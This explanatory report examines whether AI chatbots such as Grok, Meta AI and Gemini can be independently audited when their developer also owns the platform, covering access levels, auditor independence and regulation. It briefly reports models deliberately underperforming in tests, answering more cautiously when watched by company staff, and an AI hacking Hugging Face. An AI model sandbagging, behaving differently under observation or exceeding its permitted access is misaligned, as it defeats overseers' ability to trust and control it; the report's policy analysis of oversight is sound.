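# Can AI models be independently audited for safety when the developer also owns the platform?

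## What a chatbot audit examines and what a platform owner controls

An audit of an AI chatbot is a systematic examination, against a stated standard, of how the chatbot behaves and how the company behind it handles the harm it may cause. Auditing is long established in finance but still new in AI. It is harder when the company that builds a model also owns the service through which people reach it. People use Grok on the social network X, Meta AI on Facebook and Instagram, Gemini in Google's products, and ChatGPT in OpenAI's own app. An integrated company of this kind trains the model, decides when to release it to the public, and keeps the records of what happens afterwards.

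### Model, deployed chatbot and platform

The model is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces a response. Nearly all users interact with a deployed chatbot, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions the company gives it before the user's message), filters, any memory of earlier conversations, an interface, and a place on a platform. The platform is the service that holds the accounts and delivers the chatbot's output to people, whether a social network, a search engine or a standalone app.

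Programmers can also reach a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send inputs and collect outputs without going through the consumer product. Researchers like it because it is cheap and gives them control over settings and system prompts, while testing through the chat window is slow and costly. The drawback is that chatbot users never encounter the API, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*.

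The result of an audit can depend on whether the auditor reaches the chatbot through its API or its web interface, as happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked four families of chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement made an ethnonationalist argument about migration in the vocabulary of evolutionary biology. In February 2026, a version called Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API. Through Grok's free web interface, the same version answered 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. The researchers read the bare zeros as a malfunction, since slower Grok variants on the web gave moderate scores. Still, an auditor who tested only one channel would have reported that the chatbot endorses pseudo-science if that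 channel was the API, and that it rejects it if it was the web. Three months earlier, the two channels had given similar scores, 74.8 and 71.7.

Grok also behaves differently on X itself. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers at the American children's media charity posed as users aged 13 to 17 on the Grok mobile app, on the Grok website, and on X, where the @grok account replies when people tag it. They found looser guardrails on X, where Grok reinforced stereotypes more often, mimicked accents, and was less clear that well-known hoaxes are false.

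Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found in *@Grok Is This True?* that the Grok bot on X agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time on 100 posts, and that versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed more often. The size of the difference is uncertain because the sample is small and later figures differ. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 on 188 posts, close to the 59.3% at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

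None of these studies ran the same questions through all three channels, and none could confirm that each channel used the same model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, could not confirm this for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini either, because companies generally do not reveal which exact version the consumer product uses. Outsiders can observe that two channels differ, but only the company can explain why.

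### Who examines, and with what access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's claim that it ran a certain safety test. Evaluation means measuring how a system, or the organisation running it, performs. Both can happen under quite different arrangements, most of which people call "audits".

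| Kind of scrutiny | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner can see | Who decides what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | The company | Whatever management allows | The company |
| Commissioned audit | The company, which also pays | What the contract or the law grants | The contract, unless a law requires publication |
| Regulator's inspection | A public authority | What the law lets it demand | The authority, within confidentiality rules |
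| Uninvited outside testing | The testers | What any user or customer can see | The testers |

Internal oversight covers testing, review and monitoring by the company's own staff and board. It can examine everything, but outsiders tend not to find it credible, partly because companies rarely share the results, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes. Uninvited testing is at the other extreme and needs nobody's permission. The paper's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Common Sense Media's work on Grok is also uninvited testing.

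An independent audit is one whose method, conclusions and publication the audited company does not control. Some commissioned audits would meet that definition and others would not, so an outside firm's signature on the report does not establish independence. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

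An audit covers only certain products, versions, risks and dates, so a clean result for Grok's API in March would be weak evidence that the @grok account on X was safe in June.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as any user does. White-box access adds the model's internal workings: its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it forms an answer. The depth of access limits the assurance level, meaning how much confidence the audit's conclusions deserve. But when a company owns both the model and the platform, much of the evidence lies outside the model. An auditor with all of Grok's weights would still need the platform's records to find out how many teenagers received a dangerous answer last month.

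### Who owns what

Grok is the clearest case of integration, and its ownership has changed quickly. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and X with it. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, groups Grok, X and the company's AI computing in a single business segment. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). According to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to 30 September, the company now trades on Nasdaq and is evaluating a combination with Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs.

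Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and the chairman of its board. SpaceX told investors in its earlier prospectus, the *S-1*, that he would be able to decide shareholder votes. Each Class B share carries ten votes, compared with one for Class A, and Class B holders elect a majority of the directors. Class B accounts for about 87% of all votes, based on the share counts for October 2026. Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by one holder from some of its governance rules, and SpaceX said it would use exemptions of this kind. To stop a Grok release, the board would therefore have to overrule Musk, who can replace most of its members.

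Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds the Meta AI assistant that runs inside them. Alphabet's Google develops Gemini and places it in its search engine, office software and Android phones. OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, which is itself the platform because OpenAI had no existing platform to add it to. When these companies sell model access to other businesses, they act as ordinary developers and the customer is the distributor.

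### What the owner controls

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank for its help desk. The bank holds the customer accounts and conversation logs, hears complaints first and sets the terms of use. It can test the model before launch and switch suppliers if it dislikes the results. An auditor whom the developer turns away can still ask the bank, an option that doesn't exist when the developer also owns the platform.

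SpaceX matches users of Grok and X by their sign-ins to avoid counting the same person twice in its audience figures, and it separately tracks who has used Grok's AI features. These routine records also let the company relate what people do with the chatbot to what they do on the network. Outside testers have only the test accounts they create, which the company can close.

The platform owner also controls the conversation logs. Without them, testers with a handful of accounts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens to real users, which determines whether it is a public danger. X is a partial exception because Grok's replies there appear in public threads, which *Asking Grok* (2026) considers a structurally different form of deployment. That openness allowed researchers cited in *Fact-check?* to count 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and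 a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Private conversations in the Grok app, ChatGPT or Gemini leave no comparable public record.

When a user presses the report button, the company receives the report, classifies it and decides whether to tell anyone else. The company also writes the terms of use, which can forbid methods that auditors need. Wang and colleagues, who tested chatbots by automating a web browser, warn that platform terms may restrict this even for research, and that anyone repeating their work could face legal barriers.

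A developer that also owns the platform can control how widely a model's outputs spread, which a model developer alone cannot. A reply from @grok is a post, and X's recommendation system can show it to people who never asked Grok anything. Common Sense Media's testers worry about harmful replies reaching millions. *Fact-check?* summarises a study of 169,137 exchanges in which Grok's answers often reached only small audiences, though a rare reply may still reach a vast number of people. SpaceXAI publishes code for the algorithm behind X's main feed, along with system prompts for the Grok assistant and the @grok bot. These are useful, but an auditor cannot learn from the code alone who saw a particular harmful reply.

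Finally, the owner decides when to change the chatbot. In late October and early November 2025, Scarso and colleagues got scores ranging from 10 to 92 for their pseudo-scientific statement from Grok 4 on the web. About a week later the scores had settled between 70 and 75, while the average through the API remained 24.8. Musk had meanwhile reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official documentation of it. xAI does announce some edits. The programmer Simon Willison preserved a statement in which the company said it had adjusted Grok 4's prompts after the chatbot began looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Either change would have made an audit finished the day before out of date.

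### How the interests conflict

Any AI developer that assesses its own model before release faces a conflict of interest, whether or not it also owns the platform. Brundage and colleagues describe how a developer competes on capability, speed and market position while also having to judge whether its product is too risky to release. Safety staff may be pressed to narrow their tests or sign off early.

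That judgement matters more when the company also owns the platform, because a provocative chatbot can increase both use of the network and subscriptions, and a filter that makes it duller can reduce both. SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for AI. X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026 and Grok about 117 million, according to Social Media Today's report on the company's filing, so many X users have yet to take up Grok.

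After a chatbot is released, the company that approved it also receives the complaints and decides what counts as an incident, even though it has the most to lose from evidence of harm. If the company reports few problems, an outsider cannot tell whether the chatbot is safe, users did not bother to complain, or the company set a high threshold for incidents.

The bank in the earlier example might decline a faulty model, which gives its supplier a reason to submit to checks. X is not a separate distributor that could refuse Grok, so this check is weaker. Apple and Google can still remove the Grok app from their stores, although Google would be judging a competitor, and neither store controls the Grok website. Some governments banned the service outright when Grok's sexualised images of real people caused a scandal in the winter of 2025–26.

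These conflicts give a company reasons to ignore problems, but they are not evidence that any particular company has done so. Lawsuits and departing advertisers also give companies reasons to address problems.

### The Digital Services Act in outline

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already imposes legal duties in some of these areas. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, among them X, Facebook, Instagram and Google Search. Each must assess its systemic risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to health or to minors, and the company must act to reduce the risks it finds. It must also pay for a yearly outside audit of its compliance with the Act, give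 regulators the data they need to check that compliance, and open data to qualifying researchers who study systemic risks. These duties apply to the platform rather than the model, so they bear more directly on Grok's replies inside X than on the same model accessed through the API.

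## The case for company-led oversight

Defenders of company-led oversight usually argue that the company should run the safety work, answer for it, and bring in outside testers when it thinks they would help. EU law requires more than that of large platforms, while the United States has so far chosen an approach closer to what the companies prefer.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). They have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor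 model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, called this kind of self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that it leaves questions open. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders about earlier promises of the same sort, objecting that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

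### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The most careful industry statement on outside testing is *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The Forum holds that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". Its *Publications* list shows no later report on the subject.

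The Forum says outsiders can rerun a developer's own test, for instance when a model scores just below the level of ability that the developer considers dangerous. They can also use their own methods, including trying to break the safeguards. A developer can also bring in a specialist, such as a biosecurity expert, to design a test that its staff could not. In all these cases, the developer decides when the outside work happens and how deep it goes.

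The Forum's position covers only tests for severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. It expressly excludes broader AI auditing and compliance with regulation, so it offers no direct argument against, for example, a legally required audit of how a platform protects teenagers from its chatbot. The Forum's central sentence is also hard to disagree with, because people who favour outside audits still expect companies to test their own models. The two sides disagree about who decides when outsiders come in and what they may see.

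### Insiders know the system best

A company's engineers know which training data they changed last month, which failures they patched, and which tests the model nearly failed. An outside auditor starts with documents and has to work out which of them matter.

Some of the best support for this argument comes from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few outside organisations could assemble such a team for Grok or Gemini, but the company already employs one.

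But insiders who know about a fault don't necessarily have a reason to report it, and an auditor can interview them. Outsiders also catch things that insiders miss. The Frontier Model Forum itself observes that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran or scored the tests.

Some important questions take little inside knowledge to assess. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set out the results the company would accept before releasing a model, including a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Anyone can ask whether that threshold is sensible, but only because xAI published it. The version that took effect in June 2026 refers to thresholds without repeating the figure. Other developers are also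 inconsistent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

Models may behave slightly differently with company insiders than with the public. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, so they are a reason to design internal tests carefully but hardly a reason not to run them.

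### Models change faster than audits

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, a month after its previous flagship, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). A six-week outside audit of the older model would have described a product the company had already replaced. System prompts can change within hours, and the company's own staff can test each change before it goes out without first negotiating a contract.

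The June version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) requires evaluations before a model is released to the public. xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and says it "may" run smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident. The full assessment therefore need be no more frequent than a yearly audit. The speed advantage comes from the smaller evaluations, which xAI can choose whether to run.

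An auditor can avoid part of the problem by examining how the company approves changes: which tests it runs, who signs off, and whether anyone has ever stopped a release. These procedures change more slowly than the models. Financial auditors similarly test a company's controls over payments without checking every payment. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover both the developer's practices and its products.

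Sound procedures can still let a bad update through, so auditing them would not establish that today's chatbot is safe. How much that matters depends on how much a chatbot's behaviour changes between versions. If most updates have little effect on safety, a three-month-old audit is still useful, but the swings in Grok's scores on the pseudo-scientific statement are a reason not to assume that updates have so little effect.

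### Access exposes secrets

An outsider with deep access could leak a model's weights, which would give a rival the product without the expense of training it. A leaked, detailed description of a safety filter would help people get past it. Conversation logs could also leak, and they contain medical worries, family quarrels and business plans from users who never agreed to let an auditor read them. An integrated company has more to protect than an ordinary developer because it may be able to link those conversations to a person's social-media account.

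The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to give assessors only the information they need. In its 2025 framework, xAI reserved the right to redact published information to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It said it might show unredacted versions to government agencies or vetted outside red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) "as necessities dictate".

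These are serious concerns, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. They propose giving auditors secure access to the material without publishing it. Illinois's new law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, includes a version of this compromise. A developer may redact its audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must still publish the redacted report and a summary of the findings, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains.

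In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as the company's own risk staff and a right to publish. The weak point is that the developer would decide what to redact. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, though not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

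Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who sees the material and what they publish, but a much weaker reason to let the company decide whether anyone sees it at all. The case for company control would be stronger if secure access failed to prevent leaks or was too restricted for auditors to learn much, which are both factual questions.

### Outside expertise is scarce

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Before the bill became law, Amy Bos of NetChoice, an internet trade association, asked the governor to veto it. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, Bos (2026) argues that the audits would have no defined method, that nobody licenses or certifies AI safety auditors, and that the "generally accepted auditing standards" named in the bill do not exist for frontier models. She says companies would have to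 hire auditors who don't exist or risk penalties of up to $3 million, and that compliance would take money away from safety research. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) likewise told an Illinois senator that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow.

The shortage of auditors is real. The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The policy implications are less clear. *Show Your Work*, from a centre at New York University's Stern business school, replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit requirement will draw people into the field. The auditor also only has to check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, not judge whether the model is dangerous.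 That makes the audit easier to staff, but a developer with a weak framework could pass.

Companies that invite outside testers voluntarily draw on the same small pool, so the shortage is an argument against any ambitious outside testing, whether voluntary or required. Under the White House accord, six large companies are due to hire auditors by the end of the year. If all six find competent ones, it will be hard to claim that such auditors don't exist.

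Not all of the companies object to compulsory audits. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for required third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a shared standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A shared body could make better use of scarce experts than separate teams at every company, although its independence would depend on who ran it.

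### Lawsuits and reputation already punish failure

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, with or without an auditor. OpenAI faces a class action over its AI's hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

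Owning both the model and the platform arguably strengthens this incentive. When a bank's help desk uses another company's model and gives a customer ruinous advice, the bank and the developer can blame each other. SpaceX owns both Grok and X, so it can't blame another company for a bad Grok reply on X, and the reply hurts the reputation of both the chatbot and the network.

Still, a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the company holds most of the evidence the person suing needs. It is also unclear which laws apply to chatbot harms, an uncertainty Anthropic's prospectus cites. Some harms may never lead to a lawsuit. For example, if a chatbot slightly misinforms ten million people about a vaccine, probably none of them has a claim worth bringing.

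Reputation depends on what the public finds out. Nolan (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the industry-standard safety report, saying it had run internal evaluations but giving no details. Customers could not reward or punish xAI for results they had not seen. Determining whether legal and commercial pressure has made integrated companies careful requires examining their records.

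### One company sees both the model and its use

The arguments so far apply to any AI developer. Integrated companies have one more, and it may be their best.

Suppose @grok starts giving dangerous medical advice one morning. The company can see the posts that prompted it, the complaints, and how many people have viewed the replies. It can rewrite the system prompt, delete the replies, stop X from recommending them, and check by the afternoon whether the advice has stopped. If the same model ran inside a bank's app, the bank would receive the complaints, might take weeks to pass them on, and might have to approve any change. Separating the model from the platform would add that delay to every fix.

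xAI made this advantage part of its published approach to safety. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August, and again in the December framework, it described Grok as "available for public interaction and scrutiny on the X social media platform". The company said that it monitors these exchanges and responds rapidly to risks, and it called the practice an "accelerant" for finding and reducing them. It also argued that putting the model on a public platform makes its operations transparent, because anyone can comment on what it does.

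This argument has some merit, since researchers have already used public threads to study Grok. xAI notes that most AI use is private, which limits what third parties can report. But that limit applies equally to the Grok app and website. It also applies to the gravest risks in the framework, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to ask for it in a public thread.

Readers on X can see Grok's replies, but not what the company's monitors flagged, how many complaints came in, or why a system prompt changed. Public scrutiny also begins only after release, when users are already exposed to the model's failures.

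xAI's June 2026 framework no longer includes the passage about public scrutiny or the section on third-party review. It still lists public comments on X as one of five ways the company may learn of an incident, alongside internal testing, automated monitoring, staff reports, and feedback from users and business customers.

An episode from July 2026 supports both sides. A security researcher reported that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, was uploading far more of its customers' code than its tasks required. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published the findings, without anyone installing an update, which suggests a change on the company's side. Central control seems to have made the repair very quick, but an outsider made the problem public. Most of the evidence on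 how often the company catches such faults before anyone else does is in its own records.

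## The case for independent auditors with deep access

Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to read those records. They propose that private auditors use non-public material to verify an AI company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Financial audits already work this way. Investors never see a bank's loan files, but they can read the opinion of an accounting firm that has examined them.

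Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. He now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched alongside the paper in January 2026 and aims to make such audits normal. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes him saying AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing.

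Under the proposal, private firms and nonprofits would do the auditing because governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep pace with new models. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid concentrating all oversight of AI in one institution. Public authorities would still set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

### Why publishing more is not enough

Making companies publish more about their safety work would be a simpler remedy. Brundage and colleagues favour that too, but they argue that the important details are often confidential and take expertise to interpret.

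For example, a company might report that its filter blocks 99% of requests to undress people in photographs. Readers cannot tell which requests the company tried, whether they resembled what users type, or whether it left out a worse result. An auditor could read the tests, rerun them, and say whether the 99% figure is fair without revealing details that would help people bypass the filter.

Public information will probably become less useful over time, according to the paper. Companies may keep their riskiest systems for internal use, and they may publish less about safeguards to avoid helping criminals. Models may also learn to underperform deliberately in tests.

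The paper's main warning about self-assessment comes from aviation. The American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management. This single case from another industry is weak evidence of how often AI companies misjudge their own products. Some direct evidence comes from British and American government institutes, which have found safety problems in AI models before release that the developers then fixed. Those institutes are public bodies, though, while the paper proposes private auditors.

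Publication is still necessary when companies are audited. If a company says only that it "thought about safety" before a launch, an auditor has almost nothing to verify. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against laws and good industry practice as well as the companies' own promises, but they concede that existing laws contain few substantive standards. Auditors hired under the White House accord may also have little to audit against at first. According to Stan, the companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

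### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from an unrepresentative part. In *Scaling Laws*, an interview for the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage likewise argued for auditing the organisations that build models.

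The paper describes several ways to make this mistake. An auditor may examine the flagship chatbot while a less guarded version serves business customers. The company may change a filter or system prompt after the tests. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when a harmless-looking model gains access to other software. And protecting the public product well does little good if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly secured server.

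To avoid such errors, the auditor would look at three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes decisions, including who can approve a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff feel able to object. This matters especially at an integrated company, where a product team can make a tolerable model harmful by offering it to a different audience.

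The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. Sexual images made without the subject's consent fall under misuse. According to the paper, California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't cover the relationship harms, and company policies cover them only in part. An audit limited to what those laws cover would miss some of the most likely harms from a chatbot that teenagers use inside a social network.

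### Four levels of assurance, tested on one claim

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of different depths, and state what the conclusions at each level take on trust. The paper's cost and date estimates are from January 2026. The costs are rough, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible |
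|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper's examples mostly concern cyberattacks and model training, but the levels can also be applied to a claim that an integrated company might make: "Our chatbot does not sexualise images of real people." Disproving this claim takes only one such image from the chatbot and no special access, but showing that it is broadly true is much harder.

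At level 1, the auditor examines a single system. The company provides API access to several versions of it and lets the auditor switch safety filters on and off. The auditor also reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. To test the image claim, the auditor could submit photographs of consenting adults with thousands of differently worded requests to undress them. If every attempt failed, the auditor could report that a few weeks of testing had found no way past the filters on that version. Readers would still have to trust the company's word that its platform ran the same version and filters, and that its staff followed the documented procedures.

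Level 2 covers more of the company. The auditor gets "gray-box" access, a partial view of the model's workings such as its intermediate reasoning. They also see samples of testing logs, governance records and information about past incidents, and interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they are auditing is the one the public uses.

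For the image claim, the auditor could now establish whether the company tested the image tool before launch, whether anyone overruled a warning, and whether the filter was working on the platform when the auditor checked. Incident records might show that users had got past the filter anyway. The auditor would still assume that the samples were representative and that the company was not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor could miss an image tool that the company never mentioned.

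A level 3 audit lasts for years. The auditor has white-box access to every model, may examine any system or decision, and uses automated monitoring to detect changes. If an engineer loosened the image filter, the monitoring should flag it, and the audit's certificate would be invalid until someone reviewed the change. The auditor could then draw conclusions about the whole year and all the company's products. Those conclusions would depend on the monitoring working properly and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

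Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams would inspect facilities at short notice, check the hardware for tampering, and rely on logs that nobody can secretly alter. Whistleblowers could earn rewards. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China. For the image claim, such an audit could rule out a hidden, unfiltered copy of the model on the company's machines. It could not guarantee that no user would ever find a wording that gets past the filter, or settle whether a picture of someone in a swimsuit counts as sexualised.

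The step from level 1 to level 2 probably matters most for this claim. A chatbot that digitally undresses people is more likely to result from a hurried launch or an ignored complaint than from a secret data centre, and level 2 is the first level at which an auditor examines launches and past incidents in any depth.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible for now. They count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first level 1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

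### Keeping the auditors honest

An auditor with deep access is of little use if the company can influence the conclusions. The proposal would make auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in them. People moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Many people who understand these models have worked at the companies or own stock in them, so Brundage and colleagues would let some recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. They also want to move away from having the audited company pay the auditor, but have not settled on a replacement.

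The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would record its objections and keep control of the conclusions. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it. The board would get the full report, while the public might get only a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary was fair. METR set a small precedent for this when it read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

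Continuous monitoring is meant to keep an audit up to date. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the chatbot's behaviour and settings for changes. Every certificate would list the model version and safety settings it depended on, and would lapse after an important change. Nobody has yet agreed which changes are important enough. Grok's certificate might lapse every week if the threshold were too low, but too high a threshold might let it remain valid after a change that made the chatbot dangerous.

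Auditors on long engagements may also grow too close to the staff they audit. To keep watch at the higher levels, the paper suggests placing auditors inside the company, much as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and become reluctant to criticise people who are almost their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors might help, but the paper relies mainly on having somebody else inspect their work.

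The auditors would answer to an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. This body would set standards and could check an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access. It could also fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Accreditation would have several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. To make capture harder, the board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members.

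PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found careless and box-ticking audits, which suggests that such a body can expose bad work even if it doesn't eliminate it. AI auditors have less oversight than this today. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the White House accord for not specifying who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding.

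### Who would benefit

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models, and UL Solutions tests and certifies products. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards auditors could check against, employs two of the authors and has given money to AVERI.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and no single donor supplied most of it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also discloses offers of free API use from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. He told Kahn that AVERI does not intend to conduct audits itself, although his announcement mentions plans for pilot audits.

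Some overlap is hard to avoid, since most people who know how to audit a frontier model have tried something like it. Many of the proposed rules would also constrain the authors' own employers. The strength of the argument that outsiders cannot check confidential claims doesn't depend on who makes it. The authors' interests are a better reason to be cautious about their estimates of cost and feasibility, because they want the market to grow.

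Another objection is political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. An evaluator can be financially independent of a company and still have strong views about its products. Brundage and colleagues propose a large and varied pool of auditors as a remedy. They estimate that specialised organisations now employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and they hope to enlarge this pool by training academics and by combining specialists from several firms in one team.

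### Whether the available levels are enough

A harder problem is that the two lower levels largely assume the company is honest, while much of the demand for audits comes from people who doubt that it is. The paper could not call the levels designed to catch deliberate deception ready. It also acknowledges that financial auditing has a weak record of detecting fraud, so that precedent offers little reassurance.

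The best reply is that companies can cause plenty of harm without lying, and a level 2 audit can catch careless testing, selective reporting of results, and procedures that exist only on paper. It also makes deception harder, because a company would have to keep its story consistent across logs, documents and interviews, whereas without the audit it might get away with a vague public statement. Someone who believes a company would forge those records has good reason to reject a level 2 certificate, and the assurance levels at least make that limit clear.

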